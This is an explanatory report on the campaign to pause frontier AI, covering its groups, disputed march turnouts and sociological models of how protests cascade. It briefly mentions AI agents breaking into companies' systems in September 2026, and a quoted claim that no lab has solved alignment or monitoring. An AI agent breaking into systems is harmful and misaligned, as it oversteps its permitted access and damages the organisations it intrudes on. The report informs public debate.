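# Conditions for a mass public movement to pause frontier AI

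## What is the movement to pause frontier AI, and how large is it?

The movement to pause frontier AI is a loose collection of campaign groups that want companies to stop training AI systems more capable than today's, usually until someone can show that the next ones will be safe. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. PauseAI, the best known group, began in 2023, and most of the others appeared in 2025 and 2026. The groups march, lobby legislators and collect signatures. They are small, and PauseAI's largest rally as of December 2026, in London, drew about 1,000 people. Opinion polls show, however, that far more people are uneasy about AI.

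### What a pause would stop

Companies train AI models by running vast amounts of data through specialised chips. A pause would stop them from training the most powerful new models but leave existing ones in use. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) stressed that the marchers were not trying to outlaw language models. Sloan argued that even if development stopped at once, businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing what they already have.

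Stop the AI Race, a campaign whose San Francisco marches the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi helped to organise, makes the narrowest demand. It wants the chief executive of every major AI lab to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. Because the promise is conditional, making it would not immediately stop any development. The other labs' pauses must be credible because a lab that pauses needs some way of knowing that its rivals have paused too. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to meeting the demand in a statement quoted by Sloan. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so and if systems to check on them existed. Those systems do not exist yet, and Anthropic has stated an expectation rather than made a promise.

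PauseAI wants governments to impose the halt by treaty. An early version of its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) would have barred developers from training general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless they could guarantee safety. A model would count as too powerful if it had more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, or seemed likely to outperform GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would stay legal. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and new releases, and inspectors would look for secret training by tracking chips, monitoring energy use and visiting data centres.

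PauseAI (2025) later asked for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems and dropped the name GPT-4, but kept the same limits on size and computing. Taken literally, those limits would cover new models much weaker than the ones already on sale in late 2026. According to extracts from PauseAI (2026), the April 2026 version would also let a large enough coalition of countries block the release of a superhuman system even after the agency had found it safe. For the details of a treaty, PauseAI's British chapter defers to bodies such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI. In MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would initially govern the scheme by unanimous agreement, and a technical body would track chips and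 update the limits.

"Freeze AI Now" is the slogan of Irreplaceable, an American group that organised a national walkout on 20 October 2026. Its campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, argues that the people, not the heads of technology companies, should decide the future of AI. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), the protesters wanted a pause in development so that the public and Congress could set guardrails. Their freeze would therefore end once democratic rules were in place, whereas PauseAI's would also require that someone know how to build the systems safely. A law that satisfied many of the walkout's supporters might not satisfy PauseAI's.

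### The case for and the case against

PauseAI argues for a pause on the grounds that AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at everything, including building AI, while their own researchers concede that they do not know how to keep such systems under human control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that no lab has solved alignment (making a system pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Opponents answer that a pause would hand the lead to China. When more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for an international means of slowing AI, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported, critics raised that objection at once. The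 Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* records two more objections, that the labs could stop on their own if they meant it and that big companies were seeking rules to keep out smaller rivals. Those two apply more to chief executives than to marchers, who do not run labs or have market share to protect. The China objection applies to everyone, and the usual reply, which Fortune (2026) attributes to some experts, is a deal like nuclear arms control, with verification and mutual limits. PauseAI concedes that a badly designed pause could backfire.

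### The groups

Software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* reports that by 2026 the group was present in more than 15 countries, had thousands of supporters and volunteers, and had raised about $600,000 since its start. National chapters in Britain, France and Germany belong to a federation, but PauseAI US is independent of it.

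The movement's core is smaller than those numbers suggest. PauseAI UK organised the largest pause protests anywhere, but *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), by its director, Joseph Miller, reports that perhaps 20 volunteers put in more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and another 100 or so fairly reliably turn up when asked. The chapter costs around £100,000 a year to run.

PauseAI and Stop the AI Race both worry mainly about the risks of future AI systems, especially human extinction. Miller sees this focus as an asset, reasoning that people alarmed by each advance in AI will look for the group with "pause" in its name.

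Other groups campaign against harms they already see. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. The group opposes surveillance, misinformation, the copying of artists' work and the environmental damage done by data centres, and it wants citizens' assemblies whose decisions would bind the government. Its call for a December 2026 march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, asks for regulation and democratic oversight but does not mention a pause.

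Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026. Its page includes both warnings of extinction from lab employees and complaints about lost jobs and surveillance. Irreplaceable brought many partner organisations into the October walkout.

### The turnout record

PauseAI UK held its first protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Only Miller and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, attended, according to Miller's account in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). That October, PauseAI and its allies announced protests in seven places across six countries, which *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* billed as a record. By spring 2025, the British chapter had still never drawn 50 people.

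The march of 28 February 2026, which went from OpenAI's London office past those of Meta and Google, was much larger than the movement's earlier protests, but estimates of its size vary widely. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 marchers. Transformer reported an estimated 300 at the peak, and Pull the Plug's estimate of 500 for the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. The columnist Lloyd Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, which appears to describe the same event, saw 100 people at the opening rally. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer recalled walking with "thousands".

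Most of these figures can be true together because they measure different things. A crowd is smaller at the start than at its peak, and the peak is smaller than the total number who came at some point. Miller says that PauseAI's numbers tend to reflect the most people present at one time. That is hard to count on a moving march, and in February nobody could find a spot from which to see all of it, so Miller calls the 300 "highly uncertain". Joint events are also hard to divide between groups, since many people came for both PauseAI and Pull the Plug, and either could claim them. These differences don't account for the "thousands". Two sets of organisers with every reason to count generously reported only 300 and 500, and a participant in the middle of a march can't easily judge its length.

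Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco on 21 March. Coinlive's *San Francisco Streets Become A Stage For AI Opposition* put the crowd at around 200, while David Krueger, one of the speakers, suggests roughly 150 in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. Krueger limits the title's claim to AI safety protests because marches against data centres may well have been bigger. Sloan put attendance at a second march, on 11 July, in the low hundreds.

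The movement drew a burst of attention in September. AI agents had broken into companies' systems, and Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned publicly that the labs were gambling with people's lives. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days. Far fewer people turned up at the two protests counted here. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports about two dozen protesters at a software conference on 17 September. KQED found about two dozen outside OpenAI's San Francisco office during the October walkout, which had rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses. If 50 sites had each drawn that many, the national total would have been about 1,200, but there is no evidence that San Francisco was typical.

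The record turnout then came in London, where PauseAI UK led a march from the BBC to Downing Street on 21 November. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported close to 1,000 people, most of them young, while *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reported "hundreds". Two weeks later Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion marched the same route. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, a short report on a small trade site, again gives "hundreds". Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, for a Telugu news site, called that march huge.

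| Date | Place and event | Turnout | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, first PauseAI UK protest | 2 | Foot |
| To spring 2025 | London, largest PauseAI UK protest | under 50 | Miller |
| Summer 2025 | London, PauseAI | a few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | over 300; 500 across the day; "thousands" | PauseAI; Transformer; Extinction Rebellion UK |
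| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | roughly 150; around 200 | Krueger; Coinlive |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | low hundreds | Sloan |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | about two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October 2026 | Walkout in 50 US cities and campuses | about two dozen at OpenAI, San Francisco | KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | London, PauseAI UK | "hundreds"; close to 1,000 | Anadolu Ajansı; CiudadCCS |
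| 5 December 2026 | London, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | hundreds | Mills |

PauseAI's London protests have clearly grown, though not steadily. Miller describes them as doubling roughly every seven months. In the February 2026 press release, Miller said that every protest was bigger than the last, but later acknowledged that the February 2025 protest was smaller, because Miller was busy and put less work into it. Reported turnout in San Francisco rose and then fell sharply, but the comparison is unfair because the March and July marches were on Saturdays and the September and October rallies were on working days. The December march in London appears to have been smaller than November's, and no report gives it a larger turnout, but different groups organized it around a different demand.

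Miller's explanation for the dip is that attendance, in Miller's experience, always follows the work organisers put in. Krueger saw something similar in San Francisco, where almost everyone came because they knew someone else who was going, despite all the flyers. A crowd like that grows about as fast as its organisers can recruit people. Tens of thousands signed up in September, but the November march drew only about 1,000. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most one in twenty of those who signed up took part. Some of the rest will have lived too far from London.

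### Words for how a protest grows

Researchers use the term "cascade" for growth that no longer depends on organisers' effort because each group of joiners brings in the next, so that a small start leads to a large turnout. Whether a cascade can begin depends on people's thresholds, meaning the number or share of others who must already be taking part before a person will join. Someone with a threshold of zero protests alone, as Stewart was prepared to do in 2023, while someone else might join only after seeing 10,000 people in the street.

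Miller uses "threshold" differently, to mean the amount of evidence each person needs before AI starts to worry them. In this account, more people become worried as AI improves, each independently of the others. Enough people could become worried this way to fill a march, but it would not be a cascade, because they would be responding to AI rather than to each other.

Salience is how much an issue matters to someone compared with everything else in their life, regardless of which side they take. Sloan's march in July passed a baseball stadium during a game. Sloan thought most of the fans inside would have agreed with the marchers rather than the AI companies, but they had come to watch baseball.

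An elite signal is a public statement or act by a politician, expert, company leader or institution that changes what others believe or dare to do. Coxon's warning may be one, and Miller thinks it was a major reason for the September sign-ups. But it came in the same weeks as the news of AI agents breaking into companies, and the sign-up figures don't show how much each contributed.

A movement stalls when participation stops growing, or stops affecting policy, before the movement has won its demand. A movement can therefore stall even while a million people march, if governments don't change their policies. The turnout of two dozen people outside OpenAI in October may have been an early sign of a stall in San Francisco, or it may have been low only because it was a Tuesday.

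## How can a small protest turn into a mass movement?

A protest of two dozen people outside an office could mean that hardly anyone else cares, or that thousands care but are each waiting for others to go first. Someone watching can't tell which. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gave sociologists a standard way to think about the difference. Granovetter took people's preferences as given and asked only how they add up when each person's decision to join depends on how many others already have. His main example is a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and walking out of lectures too, and it fits a march just as well.

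### A crowd of 100 and a crowd of one

A riot can spread through a whole crowd of 100 people if their thresholds, the number of others who must be rioting before each person joins, run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window alone. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the riot would end with the person who broke the window. Everyone else would see one rioter, and nobody would join at one. The average threshold would move only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

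Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, show that for everyone in a group of N people to join, more than L people must have thresholds of L or less, for every L from 0 to N − 1. Growth stops at the first L where this condition fails. In the altered crowd, it fails at 1 because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. Macy and Evtushenko also describe 100 people who would each join as soon as one other person did. They are much more willing on average than the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, but nobody joins if none of them will go first.

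Whether a protest grows depends partly on who happens to be there. Suppose that a person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and that 1% of a city's people have each threshold from 0 to 99. In a crowd of 100 with one person at each threshold, everyone would riot. But Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 were drawn at random from the city, 37% would contain nobody with threshold 0, so nobody would riot. Another 14% would contain one person with threshold 0 but nobody with threshold 1, so over half of the crowds would produce at most one rioter.

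### The rule and its graph

For larger populations it is easier to work with shares than with individuals. Let F(x) be the share of the population with thresholds at or below x, and let r(t) be the share taking part in round t. The people who take part in the next round are those whose thresholds r(t) has reached, so

r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

If 60% of people are out this round, next round's turnout is the share of people with thresholds of 60% or less.

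A graph of F has this round's turnout on the horizontal axis and next round's on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100%. The curve rises from left to right. Along a diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, next round's turnout equals this round's. Turnout grows where the curve is above the diagonal, shrinks where it is below, and stays the same where they cross.

A resting point is stable if the curve goes from above the diagonal to below it as turnout rises. If a few extra people joined, they would find too few others there and go home, and if a few people left, others would replace them. A resting point is unstable if the curve goes from below the diagonal to above it, because a slightly larger turnout would keep growing and a slightly smaller one would keep shrinking. A protest that starts from nothing grows to the first stable point and stops, even if a much larger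 turnout would also sustain itself.

### The same average, two different turnouts

An even spread of thresholds from 0 to 99 is a simplification. Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25% and changed its standard deviation, a measure of how widely thresholds vary around the average.

Each step can be worked out by hand by subtracting 25 from the current turnout, dividing by the standard deviation, and looking up the share of a normal distribution that lies below the result. With a standard deviation of 12 points and no one yet protesting, (0 − 25)/12 is −2.08, so 1.9% of people turn out unprompted. The next step is (1.9 − 25)/12, or −1.93, which gives 2.7%. With a standard deviation of 13 points, the first step already gives 2.7%, and turnout takes a very different course.

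| Round | Turnout, standard deviation 12 | Turnout, standard deviation 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 11.8% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 15.5% |
| 9 | 3.9% | 23.3% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 44.9% |
| 11 | 4.0% | 93.7% |
| 12 | 4.0% | nearly 100% |

With a standard deviation of 12, the curve crosses the diagonal three times: at 4% (stable), at about 8.6% (unstable) and close to 100% (stable). If an outside event briefly raised turnout to 7%, turnout would fall back to 4%. If the event raised it to 10%, nearly everyone would end up joining. As the standard deviation increases, the two lower crossings move towards each other. They merge at a standard deviation of about 12.2, with turnout near 6%, and then disappear. At 13, the crowd grows until it includes almost everyone. Granovetter admitted that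 there was no obvious sociological reason for such a small change to have such a large effect.

These two populations have the same average threshold but differ in how many people will go first or nearly first, so average opinion is a poor guide to turnout. Widening the spread of thresholds beyond the tipping point, however, slowly lowers the final turnout towards 50%, because more and more people have thresholds that no crowd could meet.

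The early rounds also predict the outcome poorly. With a standard deviation of 13, the gains shrink at first, from 1.6 points to 1.3 to 1.2. After four rounds, an observer would have seen growth slowing in both crowds and could reasonably have predicted that both would stall.

### People who never join

Some people won't march no matter how many others do, perhaps because they like AI, live too far away or hate crowds. Granovetter gave them a threshold of 100%. If they make up a fifth of the population, turnout can't rise above 80%.

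Never-joiners cap turnout, but the larger problem is that they can slow or stop its growth. If one person in ten, chosen at random, becomes a never-joiner in the crowd with a standard deviation of 13, every value of F falls by a tenth. Turnout still reaches the new cap of 90%, but takes about 20 rounds instead of 12. If one person in five is a never-joiner, turnout stops just below 5%. A turnout of 80% would sustain itself once reached, but the crowd never gets there, because some of the never-joiners would have been early joiners.

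The great majority of people would surely never join a march about AI. If that were true of 99% of people in Britain, the other 1% would still make a crowd of nearly 700,000. But their thresholds would all have to be below 1% of the population, since that many others would never turn out. People probably wait for something more concrete than a national percentage, perhaps 1,000 others or three of their friends.

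Granovetter tried giving friends' decisions extra weight. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined, and someone with a threshold of 50% has 20 friends there, of whom 15 have joined. If each friend counts double, that person sees 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Friendship can also stop a protest. When Granovetter's team simulated the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, adding friendships most often left a single rioter, because people whose friends held back saw a smaller share of rioters than the actual share.

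### People who act out of turn

In Granovetter's model everyone follows their threshold exactly, but Macy and Evtushenko let people make mistakes. In their version, someone with threshold T, facing a turnout of L (both in per cent), takes part with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.2(T − L))). A person with a threshold of 25 will therefore take part about seven times in a thousand when turnout is zero.

That small amount of randomness changed the results a lot. Macy and Evtushenko simulated 100 crowds of 100 people, using Granovetter's average threshold of 25 and the critical standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds grew to include nearly everyone and the rest failed. When people made occasional mistakes, all the crowds grew to include everyone within about 25 rounds, because whenever growth stalled, someone eventually joined before their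 threshold was met. Crowds of 1,000 took about ten rounds, while crowds of ten stayed hard to predict. Mistakes also started some crowds that had too few instigators.

So one missing person probably matters less in a whole country than in a crowd in a single square. In the simulation, though, everyone can see everyone else and can try again any number of times. PauseAI UK's protests are months apart, and at four a year, 25 rounds would take more than six years.

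### Why revolutions come as a surprise

Granovetter did not ask where thresholds come from, but the economist Timur Kuran offered an answer for countries where opposition is dangerous. His *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) begins with examples of well-informed people who failed to foresee revolutions. In early 1917 Lenin told a Swiss audience that older revolutionaries would not live to see Russia's great explosion. The CIA judged the Shah of Iran very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell. Even in December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him once his French visa expired.

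In Kuran's model, each person has a private opinion of the government and a public one, which may differ. Hiding one's real opinion because of what others think or might do is called preference falsification. People weigh the discomfort of pretending against the rewards and punishments for publicly taking either side, and each side can reward its supporters better the more of them it has. They ignore their own effect on the outcome, since one person among millions has hardly any. People's thresholds for switching sides therefore differ partly because pretending bothers some more than others. Someone who hates the government will switch while the opposition is still small, but someone who is only mildly dissatisfied will wait until it is large.

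In one of Kuran's numerical examples, public support for the opposition is stable at either 0% or 80% of the population, with a tipping point at 50%. At 0%, the government appears to have everyone's support, and it would survive any event that led people to expect less than half the country to come out against it. Kuran then supposes that the opposition gets better at rewarding its supporters, perhaps with money from abroad. The tipping point falls to 20% and the upper stable point rises to 100%. Public support for the opposition is still zero, so nobody can see that anything has changed, but a much smaller shock will now bring the government down.

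In this model, discontent alone does not start a revolution. In another example, a fifth of the population privately sides wholly with the opposition, and still nobody speaks up. Once a revolution begins, people stop pretending and years of grievances come out, which makes the revolution look inevitable afterwards. Kuran soon applied the same argument to Eastern Europe, where communist governments fell in the year the paper came out.

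Much of this applies poorly to AI. British voters who want a pause can say so without risking prison, and pollsters have already asked for their views. People may still misjudge what their neighbours think, but a march cannot reveal opposition that newspapers have reported for years. Kuran's argument probably fits AI companies better, because employees who speak out may risk their careers. The petition of July 2026, with more than 1,200 signatures from AI company staff, showed worried employees how many others there were.

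### What a march tells the people who stay at home

Protest in Leipzig grew as fast as the threshold models allow. About 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church on 4 September 1989, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. Demonstrations followed on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September, and turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell, according to Susanne Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997). Turnout doubled roughly every eight days between 4 September and that peak, while PauseAI UK's protests double every seven months, by Miller's estimate. No group organised the Leipzig gathering of 9 October, according to the publisher's summary of *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995), by Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern.

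Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) explains the growth of the East German marches by what people learned from them. Each East German knew something from personal experience about how bad the regime was, but not what everyone else knew. Turnout made some of that knowledge public. In Lohmann's theory, observers look at how far turnout exceeds expectations and discount the people who would have come anyway.

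A hypothetical example shows why observers learn more about a regime from moderates' turnout than from activists'. Suppose a city has 100 committed activists, 90 of whom will march whether the regime is tolerable or terrible. It also has 10,000 moderates, of whom 2% will march if the regime is tolerable and 10% if it is terrible. Observers should then expect 290 marchers under a tolerable regime and 1,090 under a terrible one. If about 1,000 people march, everyone at home has good evidence that the regime is terrible. That evidence comes entirely from the moderates, because the 90 activists would have marched either way. Bringing in another 100 known activists would make the crowd bigger, but observers would learn nothing more about the regime.

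A march that works this way eventually stops telling people anything new. Leipzig had 42 Monday demonstrations in five waves between 1989 and 1991. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* says they "died a slow death" as they became less informative.

PauseAI UK seems well placed on this account. Miller reports that many of its members had never done any grassroots campaigning, and the group keeps its tone measured to attract people who are not very political. A minister should learn more from a thousand such marchers than from a thousand veterans of climate protests, provided the minister can tell the two groups apart. Expectations also matter, and Miller's published growth rate would have taken the 300 marchers of February to about 730 by November. A turnout close to 1,000 comfortably exceeds that, but the "hundreds" that Anadolu Ajansı reported may not. A march, unlike a poll, can show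 how many people care enough about AI to give up a Saturday.

Expectations also affect who turns up. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, Lohmann describes a game with ten people, at least three of whom must revolt to change the regime. Success is worth 1 to each person, and each has a private cost of taking part between 0 and 1. People join only if the chance that their participation decides the outcome is greater than their cost. The game has three equilibria. Nobody joins in the first, while each person joins with probability 3.6% in the second and 28% in the third. The revolt succeeds less than once in 200 tries in the second equilibrium and more than half the time in the third. The costs and benefits are the same in all three, and only people's expectations of each other differ. Lohmann concedes that this kind of theory has difficulty explaining crowds of hundreds of thousands, since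 almost nobody in them could be decisive.

### PauseAI UK's bell curve

Miller's thresholds also form a bell curve, but they are amounts of evidence about AI rather than numbers of other marchers. If E(t) is the evidence at time t and G(x) is the share of people whom an amount x of evidence would worry, then the share who are worried at time t is G(E(t)). Turnout is the fraction of those people whom organisers bring out, so in this model it does not depend on last month's turnout.

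Granovetter borrowed an example from Max Weber. When a shower starts, people in the street put up their umbrellas at about the same time because each of them is reacting to the rain. In Miller's model, people react to AI progress in the same way. If AI stopped improving, the number of worried people would level off, whereas a cascade already under way could continue.

The model also doesn't quite produce the steady doubling that Miller hopes for. On a bell curve, going from 0.1% of people worried to 0.2% takes about 0.21 standard deviations' worth of evidence, while going from 12.8% to 25.6% takes 0.48. Each doubling needs more evidence than the last, so evidence would have to accumulate faster and faster to keep the doubling time at seven months. AI progress may be producing evidence that quickly, but Miller's claim that the number of worried people will grow in step with AI's capabilities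 is an extra assumption.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people's reactions to AI will depend on how they and others interpret it as well as on what it objectively does. A mathematical proof by AI might frighten one person, delight another and bore a third. He is criticising scenarios of AI catastrophe, but his objection applies equally to a model in which AI progress produces public alarm at a fixed rate.

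Doubling every seven months would take PauseAI UK from 1,000 marchers in November 2026 to a million in September 2032. In Miller's own scenario, a mass movement forms sooner. Doubling continues for a while, then a serious AI accident alarms millions of people at once, and volunteers spread the sign-up page through their networks. In that last step, people have some influence on each other, which the bell curve leaves out.

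Both models can be true at once, which makes turnout harder to forecast. Suppose evidence about AI slightly lowers the number of fellow marchers each person needs before joining. In the crowd with an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 points, turnout settles at 4%. If everyone's threshold falls by half a percentage point, nearly everyone joins. Steady AI progress could therefore produce years of slow growth and then a sudden jump, even without an accident to trigger it.

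### Telling the two apart

The most useful evidence would come from a protest that was unusually large or small for a reason unrelated to AI. In a cascade, a poor turnout should reduce turnout at the next protest. PauseAI UK had one such protest in February 2025, which was smaller because Miller was busy. Attendance had recovered to a few dozen by that summer and reached about 300 a year after the dip. This is only weak evidence against a cascade, because a few people on holiday could explain a dip in a crowd that small, and people who would join only a crowd of thousands would not have noticed protests this small.

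The September 2026 sign-ups look more like people reacting separately to the same news than like a cascade, since tens of thousands responded within days. PauseAI UK could check by asking them when they first worried about AI and what made them sign up. On Miller's model, most would have become worried shortly before signing up. In a cascade, many would have been worried for years and acted when they saw others acting. The timing of the sign-ups would also help. People reacting to news should arrive in a burst that fades with the headlines, while people recruited by friends should keep arriving in waves, through links those friends sent.

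Where a movement grows can also help distinguish Miller's model from a cascade. News about AI reaches Leeds and London on the same day, so Miller's model implies growth in both cities, roughly in proportion to the number of people in each who are ready to worry. A cascade should grow fastest where there have already been marches. But organisers tend to put their effort into places with many members, which would produce the same pattern as a cascade.

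### Why nobody can read thresholds in advance

Predicting a cascade is even harder than distinguishing the two models after the fact. It requires knowing people's thresholds before they act, which Granovetter acknowledged is difficult. Thresholds depend on the situation as well as the person. Someone who would join 500 others on a sunny Saturday might need 5,000 on a working Tuesday. People also can't judge crowds precisely enough to know their own thresholds, and may not be able to tell whether 15% or 20% of a group has joined.

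Surveying protesters afterwards has its own problems. Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed 1,300 people in Leipzig in late 1990, and many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann objected that by then they all knew the revolution had succeeded, and would hardly have answered the same way if it had failed. Opp replied that the surveys were still better evidence of the protesters' attitudes than Lohmann's formal model, which contained no data. Both have a point, but neither the surveys nor the model would have provided a forecast in August 1989.

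Even if everyone answered honestly, a poll might not be precise enough to predict turnout. In the two bell-curve crowds, a poll of 1,000 people would find about 19 who would march alone in the crowd where 4% turn out, and about 27 in the crowd where nearly everyone does. That difference is roughly the poll's margin of error.

The best attempt Granovetter could report used records of what people did. David Dozier had data from 23 Korean villages on the month when each woman first adopted family planning, if she did, between 1964 and 1973. The order of adoption gave a rough threshold for each woman. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how thresholds varied with women's circumstances, then predicted adoption in the other five. When circumstances explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the predictions were worse than those from ordinary statistics. When they explained more than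 half, the predictions were far better, and many were almost exactly right. But some of the information used to make the predictions could not have existed before the period they covered. A similar study of pause protests would need records from many cities of the order in which people joined, and so far only London has had a march of more than a few hundred people.

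## Does seeing others protest make people join?

Threshold models assume that people become more willing to protest as the crowd grows. Economists call participation a complement when others' turnout makes a person more likely to join, and a substitute when it makes them less likely to. Someone may go on a march because friends are going, or stay at home because they think a crowd of 10,000 doesn't need them. According to *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024), most theoretical work on protest concentrates on coordination, where turnout attracts more turnout. Several field experiments have instead found that others' turnout makes people less likely to join.

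Even if crowds do attract people, they can attract only those who notice them, and most people notice their own friends and colleagues first.

### Too few contacts, or too many

In Granovetter's basic model, everyone sees everyone else. Duncan Watts dropped that assumption in *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002), where people see only their own contacts and join once a certain fraction of them, the person's threshold, have joined. A single joiner can therefore move someone with k contacts only if that person's threshold is at most 1/k. Watts called such people "vulnerable". *Local cascades induced global contagion* follows Watts in calling people with higher thresholds "stable". "Innovators" have a threshold of zero and start by themselves.

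Suppose that 12 people will each join once a quarter of their contacts have, and that one of them starts protesting.

| Who knows whom | Contacts each | One starter's share of a contact's circle | Final turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate pairs | 1 | 100% | 2 |
| A ring of neighbours | 2 | 50% | 12 |
| Everyone knows everyone | 11 | 9% | 1 |

In the pairs, the starter easily persuades their partner, who knows nobody else to persuade. In the ring, the protest spreads from neighbour to neighbour until everyone has joined. When everyone knows everyone, the starter is only one of the eleven people each person knows and persuades nobody, although three starters would be enough to persuade everyone else.

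In a large random network, a single starter can set off a cascade only if vulnerable people form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network, as *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) explains. Let P(k) be the share of people with k contacts, ρ(k) the chance that such a person is vulnerable, and z the average number of contacts. Following a random tie leads to a person with k contacts with probability kP(k)/z, because well-connected people sit at the end of more ties. If that person is vulnerable, they open up k − 1 further ties. The protest keeps spreading if each tie opens up more than one new tie on average:

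Σ k(k − 1) ρ(k) P(k) / z > 1.

If everyone has the same number of contacts, this reduces to (k − 1)ρ > 1. Granovetter's crowd with an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 points stalled at 4% when everyone could see everyone, but under this condition, whether protest can spread depends on how many contacts each person has. The figures here exclude the 1.9% who need no prompting. With two contacts each, almost everyone else is vulnerable, but each tie opens up only 0.96 new ones, so the protest dies out. With five, 32% of people are vulnerable and each tie opens up 1.28, so the protest can spread. With ten, fewer than 9% are vulnerable and each tie opens up only 0.78, so the protest dies out again.

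This condition applies to a single starter. A large enough number of starters will set off a large cascade even when it isn't met, according to *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion*. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) describes how a protest in a finite network can also spread between clusters when several people in one cluster share a stable friend who links them to another. But the basic point holds up well. Someone who follows 500 people online and sees one of them at a march has seen 0.2% of their contacts protest. If the marcher is one of their six close friends, they have seen 17% of those friends protest.

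### When one friend isn't enough

People may need to see several contacts taking part before they decide to march, while a single contact can be enough to pass on news. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), Damon Centola and Michael Macy called spread that depends on several contacts "complex contagion". They argued that people want confirmation from more than one source before they do something demanding, risky or socially awkward. When several friends take part, an unfamiliar act looks more credible and legitimate, and they share any risk.

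In complex contagion, where people join only after several of their contacts have, a distant friendship that would help a rumour spread can stop a protest. For example, people in a long row might each know the two nearest people on each side, and march only if two of their contacts do. If persons 1 and 2 start, person 3 knows both of them and joins, person 4 knows persons 2 and 3 and joins, and the protest spreads down the row. But if person 2 knew someone in another city instead of person 4, then person 4 and the distant friend would each know only one marcher. Neither would join, and the protest would stop at person 3.

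Risky action may therefore spread better through local groups whose members know each other's friends than through online ties between distant people. In the simulations that *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) reviews, large cascades occur more easily on clustered networks. But clustering can also stop a protest from spreading between groups. If people join only after seeing two others march, and a student society and a trade union branch share only one member, the march won't spread from the society to the branch. Centola and Macy argued that groups need wide bridges, meaning several overlapping ties between one group and the next.

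### The 25% experiment

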